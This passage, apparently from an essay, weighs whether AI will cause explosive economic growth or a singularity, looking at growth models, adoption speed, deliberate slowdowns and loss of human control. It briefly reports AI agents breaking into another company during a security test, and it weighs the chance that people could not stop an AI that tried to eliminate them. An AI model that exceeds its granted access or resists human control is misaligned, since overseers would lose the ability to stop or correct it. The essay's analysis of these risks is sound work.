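where *a* measures how much output rises when *K* does. If *a* is 1, doubling *K* doubles output. When part of the output goes into more *K* and part into research, growth accelerates if *r* + *a* is greater than 1, where *r* is the returns to research. For the US economy as a whole, they put *r* at about 0.32, far below the estimates for AI software.

If labour accounts for 70 per cent of production, as they assume elsewhere, *a* is about 0.3 today and the sum is 0.62, so growth doesn't accelerate. If AI could do every job, investors could add workers as well as buildings, so *a* would be close to 1 and the sum about 1.32. Even if land and other inputs that nobody can produce limited *a* to 0.7, the sum would be just above 1. This condition is easier to meet than the one for the software loop, where *r* alone had to exceed 1, because a growing economy can also build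 more hardware.

The formula gives the direction of change but not its speed. In their second argument, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the speed from the price of an artificial worker. If the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough hardware to match it cost around $15,000 when they wrote. At that price, they calculate, an economy that invests a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year without any new technology. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The price of computing halves about every two and a half years, so it would fall tenfold in about eight years. Their estimate excludes the price of robots, which physical work would require.

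A third argument applies even if AI can't do everything. If AI did nine tenths of all tasks in practically unlimited amounts, and the remaining tasks were as hard to replace as in Benjamin Jones's laboratory, there would be a one-time rise in output of about a hundredfold. Output would grow by 30 per cent a year if this rise took about 17 and a half years, but by only about 10 per cent a year if it took fifty. So whether there is an explosion can depend on how quickly firms adopt AI.

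Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Davidson's estimate was more than 10 per cent, based on a chance of over 30 per cent that good enough AI arrives this century and a chance of over a third that explosive growth follows. The 30 per cent figure now looks low, because the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. Most of the remaining doubt is therefore about whether explosive growth would follow.

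Economists have generally not expected such a transformation. In the survey Davidson considered the best available, the experts' average forecast for growth in income per person up to 2100 was 2.1 per cent a year, and all of them thought an average above 5 per cent very unlikely. However, they had seen data only for the twentieth century, nobody asked them about AI, and they rated their own expertise in such long forecasts at about six out of ten. Their answers therefore fairly summarise the usual view, but don't show that they had considered the argument and rejected it.

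Productivity data pose a more direct challenge. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence across many countries and periods that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If an index of productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent in the first year but by only 1 per cent once it has reached 200. On this evidence, even exponential growth is too optimistic, and hyperbolic growth is much more so. But all the data come from economies in which people did the research and most of the work. They show that growth has not been accelerating under those conditions, as Davidson also says, and they can't show what would happen if machines took over that work.

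### How fast new technology spreads

The best-known case against a rapid transformation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, through many separate decisions by people who remain in charge. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

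Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. A language model can improve in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, train its staff, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. One of their examples is a widely sold program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's tests, but missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital.

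Some people compare AI to electricity. The first factory owners to adopt electricity often replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. If AI is similar, firms that simply add AI to their existing routines will see small benefits for a long time.

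Adoption figures for 2026 fit this account fairly well. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026; Alex Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). At that rate, about half a point a month, it would take almost ten years to reach 80 per cent. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports faster change in large companies. Among those with revenue above a billion dollars, 40 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

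Such surveys count a firm as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or only lets staff draft emails with it, so the figures could overstate how far AI has spread. They could also understate how fast it will spread, because technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster once early users have shown how to use them.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI, unlike electricity, can help with its own adoption. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a company that needed an IT department, security experts and special software before it could make good use of computers. A sufficiently capable AI could do all of that work itself and train the staff. He notes that about 20 years passed between personal computers becoming invaluable for most jobs and most jobs using them, and that AI has so far spread faster by nearly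 every measure.

Alexander estimates how long it will take, once AI can do 90 per cent of office and professional jobs, until it actually does half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this takes less than three years and an even chance that it takes less than ten. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer delay, though he points out that it has held back Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years. He also gives an even chance that AI will be clearly better than the greatest human experts in most fields within four years of reaching that 90 per cent level. He therefore thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive while firms are still learning to use less capable AI.

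Narayanan and Kapoor describe how organisations adopt tools, while their critics expect AI adoption to be more like hiring workers. In 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*, agreeing that AI would behave like a normal technology until systems could do nearly everything people can do, and that such systems would not be normal if they came into use soon. Their remaining disagreement is largely about step 4, whether and when machines can do the work. Surveys of how firms use today's AI provide little evidence about that.

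The economy might also grow very fast without adopting AI everywhere. Davidson mentions the economist Anton Korinek's suggestion that a separate AI economy could grow by 30 per cent a year while the human one grows more slowly. Suppose that AI companies, and the factories and power stations that serve them, made up 1 per cent of world output and doubled every year, while everything else grew by 3 per cent. Total annual growth would pass 30 per cent in about six years. But this depends on demand for what the fast sector produces. If people mainly want houses, care and food, prices in the fast sector would fall as its output rose, and it would remain a small part of the economy.

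Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Alexander notes that people normally need to work with one generation of technology for a while before they think of the next. If each generation took more than a year to spread, even the most intelligent inventors could not get through a hundred generations in a year. Superhuman AI might get around this by experimenting in its own laboratories, but it would miss what millions of ordinary users discover by accident.

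### Slowing down on purpose

The argument for rapid change assumes that nobody who can slow AI down chooses to do so for long. Chalmers listed deliberate prevention among the most likely defeaters, and in 2026 the leading companies showed that it is a real possibility.

In the summer, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after further incidents, and Reuters reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of its next model (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

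These pauses were short, and the companies meant them to fix particular safety problems, not to slow technology in general. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, a complete four-week stop delays progress by about a quarter of one doubling. Still, the companies chose to stop when they could have carried on, so the speed of AI progress depends partly on what companies decide. A longer or wider pause would need agreement among competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to only the first without waiting for others.

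Competition makes it hard to go further alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Fisher and Severini point out that Vinge's 1993 essay included the desire for competitive advantage among the forces driving the Singularity, and they think that belief in the outcome strengthens this force. A government convinced that superintelligence is coming has a reason to build it first, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

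The US government has also resisted slowing down. In September 2026 President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. That month he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Governments could restrict large training runs, ban AI from certain kinds of work, or use copyright law to keep data from developers. But better software and cheaper chips would make such rules harder to enforce every year, and the reward for breaking them would be enormous. In about ten years, a country whose economy grew by 30 per cent a year would overtake one that started ten times larger and grew by 3 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to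 resemble those on nuclear weapons, which have slowed the weapons' spread without stopping it.

Their historical evidence is weaker than this reasoning. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial methods to itself, but smugglers defeated the bans. England was trying to keep other countries from catching up while its own industry expanded as fast as it could. Its failure shows that a leader has trouble holding others back, but it is weak evidence about what happens when the leaders slow themselves down. In 2026, a few companies in one country were far enough ahead for such a slowdown to matter.

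Population growth may be the better precedent. It had followed von Foerster's curve for nearly two thousand years, through plagues, wars and several technological revolutions, and stopped following it because people came to want other things more than large families. Societies that became much richer through AI might likewise decide that they had enough, or that they cared more about safety or stability. But companies and governments have to worry that a rival will overtake them if they slow down, a worry that families did not have when they chose to have fewer children.

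### Whether growth alone would be a singularity

Even if none of this stops the growth, and world output rises by 30 per cent a year for a decade or more, that would not necessarily be the Singularity. The Singularity is a break in the continuity of human history, which economists' definitions of explosive growth don't require.

China's experience shows that events can remain understandable during very fast growth. In four decades, hundreds of millions of people moved from farms to cities, yet the Chinese government stayed in power and could see roughly where the economy was going, because Japan, South Korea and the United States had already made a similar transition. A world economy growing by 30 per cent a year would have no richer economy to learn from. By the time a child who started school at six left at 18, the economy would be 23 times as large, and no teacher could have predicted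 what jobs it would offer, or whether it would offer any. If such growth lasted long enough, it would bring much of the unpredictability Vinge described, though a burst of two or three years probably would not.

Loss of human control is a separate question. Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that artificial agents will end up controlling humanity's future. He distinguishes it from weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. By his standard, explosive growth under human control would not be a singularity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Alexander gives what he calls a rough guess of a 50% chance that, within ten years of AI being able to do most office and professional work, people would no longer be able to stop an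 AI that tried to get rid of them.

Control could also pass to machines without an economic boom. If a government handed its courts, army and budget to AI systems while its economy grew by 2 per cent a year, its citizens would lose more say over their future than those of a booming country whose parliament could still switch the machines off.
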